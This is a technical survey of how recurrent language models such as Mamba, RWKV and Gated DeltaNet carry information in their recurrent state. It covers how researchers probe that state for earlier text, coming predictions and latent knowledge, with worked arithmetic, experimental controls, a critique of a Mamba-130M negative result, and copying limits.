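# Extracting Knowledge and Future Predictions from the Hidden State of Recurrent Language Models

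## What a recurrent language model carries forward, and what one might extract from it

A recurrent language model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its recurrent state, from each token to the next. Earlier text can influence later predictions only through those numbers. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, instead store a record of every earlier token in an attention cache and read from it, so their memory grows with the text. Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet are among the best-known recent recurrent designs.

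A recurrent language model's state is all it keeps of the text, so the state is a natural place to look for what the text contained, what the model is about to write, and what it has inferred but not written. How feasible this is depends a good deal on how the model fills the state.

### From token to prediction

Recurrent models and transformers are both trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the original Mamba models of 2023). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

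The model first looks up a vector for the current token, which is 2,560 numbers long in a model of about 2.8 billion parameters. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Layer ℓ computes an update $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ from the vector $h_\ell$ and adds it back, giving $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities.

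Each token position has its own residual stream. For each new token, the model starts at the first layer with a fresh vector. Information from earlier positions enters through attention in a transformer and through the recurrent state in a recurrent layer. Much of the literature calls the residual-stream vector a "hidden state", so a result about Mamba's hidden states may concern the residual stream rather than the recurrent state.

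### The recurrent update

Each recurrent layer has its own state. At token t the layer computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, computed from the residual stream at the current token. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets which combination of the state's numbers the layer reads at this token. The output $y_t$ goes into the residual stream after some further processing. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, include one more term, $D_t x_t$, which passes the input directly to the output, bypassing the state.

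Models with an update of this form, linear in the previous state, are state-space models (SSMs). Early ones used the same A, B and C for every token. That is a serious handicap for text, since such a model cannot skip a filler word and store a name. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed the handicap by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. They call this selection, and its simplest case needs only a one-number state. With A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

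$$g_t = \sigma(w x_t + b), \qquad s_t = (1 - g_t)\, s_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned. The number $g_t$ is the selection gate. A gate near 1 wipes the state and writes the current input, and a gate near 0 leaves the state almost as it was.

Three tokens are enough to see the mechanism. Take inputs 10, 2 and 4, suppose the gates come out as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and start from a state of zero:

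- Token 1: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Token 2: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3
- Token 3: 0.5 × 8.3 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.15

The first token contributes 4.05 of the final 6.15, the second 0.1 and the third 2. The first still contributes the most, while the second is nearly gone after one step because its gate was low when it arrived. Nobody could recover the three inputs from 6.15 alone, since the inputs 0, 2 and 12.1 give the same state with the same gates. Recovery is conceivable only because real states hold many such numbers with different gates and decay rates.

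The layer's output also depends on the readout, C. If C is 2 at the third token, the layer outputs 12.3. If C is 0, the layer outputs nothing from the state at this position, but the state still holds 6.15, and a later token with a nonzero C can read it out. A state can therefore hold content that is absent from the residual stream at the same moment, which is the main reason for reading the state directly.

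The released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 differs slightly from this formula. As Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3*, it multiplies the input by Δ itself, which is an approximation. When the gate is 0.5, Δ is about 0.69, so the code multiplies the old state by 0.5 and the input by about 0.69. Anyone who reconstructs the state by hand needs to use the rule in the code.

### How the designs differ

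In the newer designs the state is a matrix, which can be thought of as a small associative memory. The layer stores a value vector v under a key vector k by adding their outer product to the matrix, and later retrieves the value with a query. In SSM notation, B corresponds to the key, x to the value and C to the query. The table omits output gates and normalisation.

| Design | State in each layer | Update |
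|---|---|---|
| LSTM | one vector | $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t$ |
| RWKV-4 | vectors: a weighted sum and its normaliser | both decay at a fixed rate per channel, then add the new token |
| RWKV-5 | one matrix per head | $S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(w)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$, with fixed w |
| Mamba-1 | N numbers for each channel | $s_t = e^{\Delta_t A} s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$ |
| Mamba-2 | one N × P matrix per head | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ |
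| Mamba-3 | one N × P matrix per head | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \eta_t \tilde{k}_{t-1} v_{t-1}^\top + \zeta_t \tilde{k}_t v_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | one matrix per head | $S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ |

The LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, differs from the other designs because its gates f and i and its candidate content u depend on the layer's own previous output as well as on the token. Its update is therefore not linear in what came before, and training has to process the text step by step. The other designs drop this dependence, so they can train on all positions in parallel. Their states are also easier to interpret. In Mamba-2, the state is exactly the sum of all earlier writes, each scaled by the product of the decays α since it was made. However, the writes in upper layers depend on what the lower layers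 have already mixed together, so the sum is over processed vectors rather than raw tokens.

According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), the main difference between RWKV versions 4 and 5 is that the state changed from a vector to a matrix with several heads, so a finding about one version may not hold for the other.

Mamba-1 gives every state number its own decay rate. By default, the numbers in one channel are initialised with rates A of −1, −2, −3 and so on, and the step sizes start between 0.001 and 0.1. With 16 numbers per channel, the slowest number across channels starts with a half-life of almost 700 tokens, while the fastest loses about 80% of its content at every token. A Mamba-1 state therefore begins as a record of the past at many time scales, though training and selection then change these values. In *Transformers are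 SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) introduced Mamba-2, which uses a single decay number for each head, a block of typically 64 or 128 channels. This made the computation much faster and allowed a state eight times as large or more.

Everything in a Mamba-2 head decays at the same rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet can also overwrite one entry and leave the rest in place. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes this step as subtracting the value currently stored under a key before writing the new one. Suppose a head holds the value 3 under a key of length one, and a later token brings the value 5 under the same key. With a decay of 0.9, Mamba-2 ends up with 0.9 × 3 + 5 = 7.7 under that key, while Gated DeltaNet with β = 1 ends up with 5. Overwriting gives the model a cleaner memory but makes the earlier text harder to reconstruct, because the 3 is gone from that head, whereas in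 Mamba-2 it remains as part of a sum. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, gives each key channel its own decay rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 also separates the gate for erasing from the gate for writing.

Mamba-3 keeps the decaying sum of Mamba-2, adds a term for the previous token, and rotates the keys by an angle that depends on the text so far (hence the tilde in the table). The rotation lets the model track things that flip back and forth. For example, a state can track whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones by making a half-turn at every 1. A state that can only shrink cannot do this, and in the tests of Lahoti and colleagues Mamba-3 solved the task completely while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. The rotation also makes the state harder to interpret from outside, because the same content can be in different coordinates at different positions.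 Wang and Reid had to express their reading of the Mamba-3 state in the rotated coordinates of the current token.

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also carry a second, smaller state. Before the recurrent update, each layer runs a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last four inputs of each channel, so it must store those inputs. This convolutional state drops a token completely once it is four positions back. A researcher who reads both states together may recover the last few tokens from the convolutional state and wrongly attribute them to the recurrent state, which can make extraction look easier than it is. Mamba-3 has no convolution, though its update still needs the previous token's key and value.

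### How large the state is

Model publisher fla-hub's configuration for a Mamba-1 model of the same shape as the 2.8B model has 64 layers, 5,120 channels, 16 state numbers per channel and a convolution over four positions. Mamba-2 2.7B also has 64 layers, with 80 heads of 64 channels and 128 state numbers per channel (N = 128). Its convolution covers 5,376 channels because it includes the keys and queries as well as the values, as the code in *Mamba2-7B / modeling_mamba2.py* shows.

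For comparison, EleutherAI's *pythia 12b* model card lists Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size, with 32 layers and a width of 2,560. For each token, its attention cache stores a key and a value of that width in every layer, or 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers.

| State | Numbers per layer | All 64 layers | Equals Pythia's cache after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B, recurrent | 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 | 5,242,880 | 32 tokens |
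| Mamba-1 2.8B, convolutional | 5,120 × 4 = 20,480 | 1,310,720 | 8 tokens |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, recurrent | 80 × 64 × 128 = 655,360 | 41,943,040 | 256 tokens |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, convolutional | 5,376 × 4 = 21,504 | 1,376,256 | 8.4 tokens |

By the end of a 2,048-token text, Pythia's cache is 8 times the size of Mamba-2's recurrent state and 64 times the size of Mamba-1's. The cache matches Mamba-1's state at 32 tokens and Mamba-2's at 256, but only in the count of numbers. Each number in the cache belongs to a known token, while a number in the state mixes contributions from the whole text. In a Mamba-2 head, at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere when the model reads them out. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3, with a state half the size, predicts text about as well as Mamba-2, so size alone doesn't determine how much a state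 holds.

However, the state is much larger than the residual stream. One Mamba-2 layer has 256 state numbers for every number in the residual stream at the same position, so even the simplest linear classifier on that layer's raw state needs 655,360 weights. With a few thousand training examples, such a classifier can fit almost any set of labels.

### What there is to extract

One prompt can illustrate all three targets. Wang and Reid ask a model to complete a sentence about what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and to produce it the model has to work out where the Space Needle is.

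The first target is earlier text. For example, one might test whether the state halfway through the sentence still shows that the words "Space Needle" occurred, and whether they can be reconstructed from it. The second target is the coming output, which includes the next token, which may be readable in the model before the last layer has finished, and future tokens, meaning those after the next. The third is latent knowledge, which is information the model holds internally that its output does not state or contradicts. Seattle is an example because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A harder case is a model that gives a false answer while its internal values indicate the true one.

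A recurrent language model's knowledge can come from its weights or from the prompt. The weights are the parameters fixed during training, so they are the same for every prompt, and they hold facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. If the prompt mentions that the user's cat is called Orsino, only the state carries that fact once the model has moved past the sentence. The state normally starts at zero for each new text, so it cannot contain everything the model learned in training. A fact from the weights appears in the state only if the text so far has led the model to retrieve it. If a classifier trained to name cities from hidden states outputs "Seattle", the model may have inferred the city, or the state may hold only "Space Needle" and the classifier may have learned the link in its own training.

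Researchers have three kinds of tool for this work.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those numbers carry information about the property, though the model may not use that information.

A lens maps a vector from the middle of the network to scores over the vocabulary, so a researcher can read the vector as a ranked list of words. The simplest lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer.

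In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's internal numbers during a run to see how this affects the output. If replacing Seattle in those numbers with a city in another state changes the answer to fit the new city, that is good evidence that the model was using the information the researcher had read from them.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of extracting knowledge and predictions from the recurrent state, in those terms, goes back to a paper that Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI posted in April 2024. A revised version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference. The researchers were motivated by the fact that Mamba and RWKV had caught up with transformers of equal size and future systems might use such designs, but nearly every tool for looking inside language models had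 been developed for transformers. They counted as recurrent any model that generates text with constant memory and in linear time, and left out StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model, because it contains attention.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* tested three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV: steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, reading next-token predictions from intermediate layers with a trained lens, and probing for the true answer in models fine-tuned to give false ones. Most of this worked in the recurrent models too. The lens and the probes both read the residual stream. The researchers used the recurrent state only for steering, where they added vectors to it and observed how the output changed, and they did not try to decode it.

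In their conclusion, they suggest that future work explore the state further, "perhaps attempting to extract latent knowledge or predictions from it", and offer two methods developed for transformers as examples to follow. Pal and colleagues' method predicts several tokens ahead from a single vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' method moves an internal vector into a different prompt so that the model describes the vector's contents in words.

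### Recurrent layers in current models

Recurrent layers have since appeared in large models, nearly always in hybrids that mix them with attention layers. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) lists Samba, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid as recent examples. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Kimi, NVIDIA, Tencent and Qwen, with layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of their weights for each token. Wang and Reid used a 52-block Nemotron 3.5 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time.

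Attention remains in use because fixed-size states are poor at looking things up. Lahoti and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models on extracting facts from semi-structured web pages. Pure Mamba-3 scored 28.5, a transformer scored 48.9, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5. For this reason, the team expects linear recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrids.

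Extraction results are harder to interpret for a hybrid than for a pure recurrent model. A hybrid's attention layers keep an exact record of earlier tokens, so its recurrent layers don't need to store as much. Failing to find an earlier sentence in the recurrent state is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer has access to it. Wang and Reid acknowledge this limit in their Nemotron results, which leave out the attention cache. The pure Mamba models they could study have between 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the hybrids in use, so the experiments that best isolate the recurrent state come from small models.

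## Capturing the state and training a probe on it

Researchers probed the recurrent states of LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) years before Mamba. The method has changed little since, though the states have become thousands of times larger.

### Probes on LSTM-era models

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. The researchers ran the model over other texts, took the memory cell's values after the last byte, and squashed each into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to predict whether the text was positive or negative. Its accuracy on sentences from film reviews was 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system.

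Radford and colleagues used a regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and found that one unit accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 during generation, the model wrote reviews of the matching sentiment, so the model was also using the unit's value to generate text.

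A property can occasionally be read from a single unit, but someone who inspects units one at a time will miss any property that the network spreads over many of them. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) proposed training a classifier on the whole state instead. The test case was a GRU with 15 units that solved nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). A network could finish each bracket before combining it with the rest, or it could keep a running total. After the 3, the first strategy requires the value −1 and the second requires 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict each sequence of values from the state. On sums of nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values.

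They kept the probes linear so that each would read out a value rather than compute it. Testing two rival hypotheses on the same states is also good design, because a probe flexible enough to fit anything would have fitted both.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, looked for where a two-layer LSTM stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They trained separate probes on the memory cell, the output and the three gates of each layer. The probe on the upper layer's memory cell was the most accurate, at 91% on sentences where the model later gave a higher probability to the correct verb form and 65% on sentences where it favored the wrong one. They also trained a probe at each word and tested it at every other word. The results showed that the LSTM encoded number differently at the subject than at the words between subject and verb. Probes trained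 at the subject did poorly later in the sentence, while probes trained at the words in between worked at each other's positions.

Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to correct errors. They paused the LSTM after the subject, changed the cell and output values slightly to reduce the probe's error, and let the model continue. The share of sentences in which it preferred the right verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for grammatical nonsense sentences. Because the edit used the right answer for each sentence, it could not correct a model on new text. The improvement is good evidence, though, that the LSTM relied on the values the probes had picked out.

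### Choosing the layer, the token and the moment

Researchers usually train a probe for every layer because they can't tell from a model's design which layer holds a given fact. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) did this with Mamba-2 in *Beyond State Capacity* and read a stored fact from its flattened states. Picking the best of 64 layers by its test score would inflate the result, so researchers need to choose the layer using separate validation texts.

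The token should come at a comparable place in every text. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports that the overall size of the state in a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 grows as the model reads. If the positive examples tend to be longer than the negative ones, a probe can tell them apart by the size of the state alone. The results of Giulianelli and colleagues also suggest that a probe trained at one kind of position may fail at another.

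A probe at token t can read either $s_{t-1}$, the state before the update, or $s_t$, the state after it, which is the only one of the two that includes token t. Wang and Reid read the state after the update. They found similar results with the state before it, except on a typo-correction task, where the update at the probed token writes the correction into the state. A test of memory should read the state at least several tokens after the word being tested. One token is too few in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 because their short convolution also feeds each word into the next three updates.

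### Saving the state

According to Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, Gu and Dao's Mamba can return a cache containing the recurrent state after the last token. The cache also contains the convolutional state, which the researcher should leave out. The library's "hidden states" option returns the residual stream, not the recurrent state.

The cache holds only the state from the last time step, so capturing a state mid-text requires cutting the text there or feeding the model one token at a time. If a batch contains texts of different lengths and the padding comes at the end, the saved state may come from several steps after the last real token. Running texts one at a time, or batching only texts of equal length, avoids this.

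The cache class stores numbers in 16-bit precision by default, which keeps about three significant digits. Rounding can erase a small difference between two texts' values when both values are large, so 32-bit precision is safer.

### Flattening, scaling and fitting

Flattening writes the state out as one long vector. It loses no information, but the vectors take a lot of memory and need large probes. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Yarden and colleagues used, each layer's state has 128 heads of 64 × 128 numbers, or 1,048,576 in all, so a linear probe with 20 possible answers needs almost 21 million weights. They took up to 64 states from each of 12,000 training texts. Storing these in 32-bit precision would take about 3.2 terabytes per layer, so they trained the probes while the language model was running instead of saving the states to disk.

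A researcher can shrink the probe's input by probing one head at a time, which brings it down to 8,192 numbers in this model, or by keeping only the directions along which the training states vary most. Averaging over the state dimension is riskier because it can erase differences between states. Suppose a channel has two state numbers, and one text leaves them at 3 and −3 while another leaves them at −3 and 3. Both average to 0, although the states are exact opposites. The model never takes this average itself, and its readout C could pick out the first number and ignore the second.

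The next step is to centre and scale each number across examples:

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of state number j over the training texts. The test texts get the same $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. Yarden and colleagues estimated these values from their first 4,096 states and then froze them. Scaling matters because of the penalty on the probe's weights. A number that varies by 0.001 needs a weight a thousand times as large as a number that varies by 1 to have the same effect, and the penalty would all but rule that out.

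For a yes-or-no property, the probe can be a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $\sigma(w \cdot z + b)$, with the same σ as in the selection gate. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, with λ chosen on validation texts. With more weights than examples, many different probes usually fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty favours the one with the smallest weights. The penalty also makes the computation feasible, because it ensures that the best w is a weighted sum of the training vectors. With 2,000 texts, the computer then only needs the 2,000 × 2,000 table of their inner products, however long the vectors are.

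The training and test data have to be split by text. Two states from the same text share most of their content, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the text. Yarden and colleagues put all the states from a text in the same set.

### Controls

A probe can score well on held-out texts only because information leaked from the training set to the test set. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the texts, then train and test the probe again. Without a leak, its AUROC should drop to about 0.5.

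Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a tougher version. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They call the gap between the real task and the control selectivity. On the task of naming parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based model, they found:

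| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. A much smaller hidden layer, a penalty on the weights or fewer training examples could improve selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably improve it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used the property of interest or some spurious feature.

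Position is an obvious spurious feature in recurrent states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of two transformers, controlled for it by training a control probe on labels shuffled only among vectors from the same position. The control probe can still use any link between position and label, so the real probe's advantage must come from something else. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

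An untrained model is a second kind of control. Even before training, a recurrent network's state carries information about its input, so a probe may be able to detect that a certain word occurred. If a probe on the trained model does no better, it has found information that any network with that architecture would retain.

A third control leaves the model out and trains a classifier on the text alone. Radford and colleagues did this for Yelp reviews. A classifier trained on their LSTM's state reached 95.22% accuracy, compared with 93.66% for one trained on word counts and 95.64% for one that used the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words. The state clearly contained the sentiment of the review, but its accuracy is no evidence that the LSTM computed anything beyond what a classifier can get from short phrases.

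This control matters most for latent knowledge, where a probe for "Seattle" may only be detecting "Space Needle". One remedy is to test the probe on a Seattle landmark that never occurs in its training texts. The probe could still succeed if it had found the model's own representation of the city, but it would have no basis for an answer if it had only learned the landmarks' names.

Wang and Reid used a different control for their Jacobian lens, putting the state's numbers in a fixed scrambled order before reading them. This works for a lens that isn't trained on labels, but it would be useless for a probe, which would learn the scrambled order as easily as the original.

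### A negative result on Mamba-130M

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, hoped that a pretrained Mamba would supply sentence summaries without further training. They kept the weights of Mamba-130M fixed and compared four ways of getting a vector for a text:

- **Patch outputs.** They split the text into patches of 32 tokens, carried the state from patch to patch, and took the output vector at the last token of each.
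- **Mean pooling.** They averaged the output vectors over all tokens.
- **Final state.** They took the raw recurrent state after the last token and averaged the 16 numbers in each channel.
- **Orthogonal injection.** They took patch outputs again, but changed the update so that each write lost half of its component along the existing state.

Only the final-state method reads the recurrent state directly. The other methods use vectors that have passed through the readout C, an output gate and a learned projection.

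The five benchmarks were SST-2 (the sentiment of a sentence), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), STS-B (how similar two sentences are) and IMDb (the sentiment of long film reviews). For STS-B, Wagh and Singh compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the others, they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 256 units. They ran CoLA and MRPC with three random seeds, and SST-2 and IMDb with one. They used RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, for comparison.

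| Vector | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA correlation | MRPC accuracy | STS-B rank correlation | Mean cosine on STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch outputs | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% | 0.316 | 0.9999 |
| Mean pooling | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% | 0.236 | 0.9966 |
| Final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% | 0.281 | 0.9992 |
| Orthogonal injection | – | – | – | 0.259 | 0.9999 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% | 0.650 | 0.9839 |

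On IMDb, mean pooling reached 87.2%. A linear model on the patch outputs reached 73.7%, and a small transformer on the same outputs reached 51.2%, which is close to guessing. Patches therefore had no consistent advantage over mean pooling, contrary to the original hope.

On CoLA, the probe on the final state called all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. The score is a correlation between predictions and labels, and it was 0.000 with every seed. *GLUE* (2018) explains that a score of 0 means uninformed guessing.

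Wagh and Singh attribute the probe's failure to the geometry of the state, because raw states for different texts point in almost the same direction. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the mean cosine similarity between raw states was 0.9999. A sentence about a cat on a mat gave a vector that began −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032, and one about quantum entanglement gave −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033. They suggest that the probe therefore receives an almost constant input and can only learn to give the more common answer. They hypothesise that the decay and the write projection, which are the same for all texts, push every state towards one dominant direction, but they did not test this.

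### Does a cosine of 0.9999 mean lost information?

Wagh and Singh's other results are hard to reconcile with this account. A probe on the same final-state vectors scored 79.0% on SST-2, where the two classes are about equally common and guessing would score about 50%. No probe could score that high with a constant input. The SST-2 score comes from a single run, but scores on the other tasks varied by no more than about a point across seeds, so luck is unlikely to explain a margin of about 29 points over guessing.

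The patch outputs are a second problem because they reached 0.246 on CoLA even though their mean cosine on STS-B was 0.9999, which made them closer together in direction than the final states at 0.9992. STS-B depends on cosine alone, yet the final states ranked its sentence pairs better than mean pooling did, despite being closer together in direction.

The MRPC result is weak evidence either way. A probe that always answered "paraphrase" and was right in 69.9% of cases would have an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.823. The probe on the final state had an F1 of 0.818, so it may have been answering "paraphrase" nearly every time.

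CoLA is also hard to predict from a crude vector. A plain average of word vectors, which discards word order, has scored 0 on CoLA while reaching 80% on SST-2. Because 69% of the CoLA validation sentences are acceptable, a probe with only weak evidence can easily end up labeling every sentence "acceptable", which gives the same score as having no evidence.

Arithmetic offers another explanation for the collapse, which Wagh and Singh did not test. Take the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). They share an offset of length 100, and each adds a part of length 1 perpendicular to it. Their cosine is

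$$\frac{100 \times 100 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{10001} \times \sqrt{10001}} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999$$

The mean of the two vectors is (100, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. This happens with any two distinct vectors, so the test needs many texts. If acceptable sentences cluster tightly around the first vector and unacceptable ones around the second, a linear probe with weights (0, 1, −1) classifies them all correctly. If the sentences are mixed at random between the two points, no probe can succeed. The average cosine is about 0.9999 in both cases, so a researcher cannot use it to distinguish them.

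Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9999 still differ by 1.4% of their length. In the cat and quantum examples, the third number differs by 0.0001, which is 3% of its value.

A state that adds up its writes could easily develop such an offset. Suppose each write has one component shared by all tokens and another specific to its own token. Ignoring decay, the sum of the shared components grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the sum of the specific components, if they are independent, grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 tokens, the shared part is 100 times its original size and the specific part about 10 times. The states of different texts therefore point in increasingly similar directions, even though the part that distinguishes them has grown.

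Similar offsets are common in other models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four transformers. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. Standardising each dimension across examples brought the similarities closer to human judgements. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) had earlier improved word vectors by subtracting their common mean and a few dominant directions. Wagh and Singh mention such corrections as future work.

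They applied layer normalisation to the probe's input, but this leaves a shared offset in place because it treats each vector separately, subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, this gives (1.414, −0.696, −0.718) and (1.414, −0.718, −0.696), which have a cosine of 0.9998. A probe trained on such vectors receives nearly the same large input every time, so much of each training step adjusts how often it outputs "acceptable" overall, and little goes into the small differences between sentences. Orthogonal injection doesn't subtract the offset either, since it only trims each new write. That fits its results, in which the cosine stayed at 0.9999 and the rank correlation was lower than for unmodified patches.

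Averaging the 16 numbers in each channel may also have removed information that the probe needed. Mamba-130M has 1,536 channels according to the configuration that fla-hub lists (Wagh and Singh give 2,048), so the average reduced 24,576 numbers to 1,536. Wagh and Singh also don't name the layer they took the state from, and grammatical information might be readable in one layer but not in another.

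A rerun could settle most of this with little compute. It would keep all 24,576 numbers, standardise them across the training sentences, and fit a regularised linear probe at each of the 24 layers. If the CoLA score were still zero at every layer while mean pooling stayed near 0.25, that would greatly strengthen Wagh and Singh's claim that the readout supplies something a linear probe cannot get from the raw state. A clearly positive score at any layer would mean that the state had held the information and that their way of preparing the state had kept the probe from finding it.

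## How much of the earlier text can be recovered from the state

A probe or lens can find only what the state still holds, so the amount of earlier text the state retains limits how much knowledge from the prompt it can extract.

### The copying limit

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying that applies to any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. The model reads L tokens, each drawn at random from an alphabet of D tokens, followed by a marker that tells it to write the string out again. Assume it always picks the most probable token. After the marker, everything it writes depends on the state alone, because the state determines the first output token, the two together determine the next state, and so on. Each state therefore leads to exactly one output string. With |S| possible states, the model can copy at most |S|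 of the $D^L$ possible inputs correctly:

$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

Suppose the state has four bits, so 16 possible values, and the alphabet has four letters. There are 16 strings of two letters, so each can have its own state and the model could copy them all. There are 64 strings of three letters, so the model can copy at most a quarter of them. There are 1,024 strings of five letters, and it can copy at most 1.6% of them. In general, for strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ letters, the model gets more than half of the strings wrong when the state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits.

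Real states are much larger than this. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, since each token takes about 15.6 bits. The recurrent state of Mamba-130M has 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, enough for about 600,000 tokens even at 16 bits per number. A model can't use all of those bits, because decay and rounding destroy some and the readout can't separate every combination. But the counting limit can't explain why Mamba models fail on texts of a few hundred tokens.

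Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models two copies of a passage of web text and the first word of a third, and had them continue it. A Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did far better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words made both kinds of model do worse, and the largest Mamba failed on every string of 300 tokens. This suggests that Mamba relies heavily on the regularities of ordinary text to reproduce it.

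*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses the model's dimensions to derive a more realistic limit on how many key–value facts a simplified, linear Mamba can store and look up accurately. The predictions closely match results on synthetic tasks, and pretrained Mamba-2 models follow the same general trends, but it isn't yet clear whether the law holds for ordinary language.

A copying test can also miss information that is still in the state. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) gave 8-billion-parameter models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes when the input exceeded about 500 tokens, but their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places. A test that counts only perfect answers would score these as complete failures. It also can't show whether the state has lost the number or the model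 has failed to read it out.

### Rewriting the text from the state

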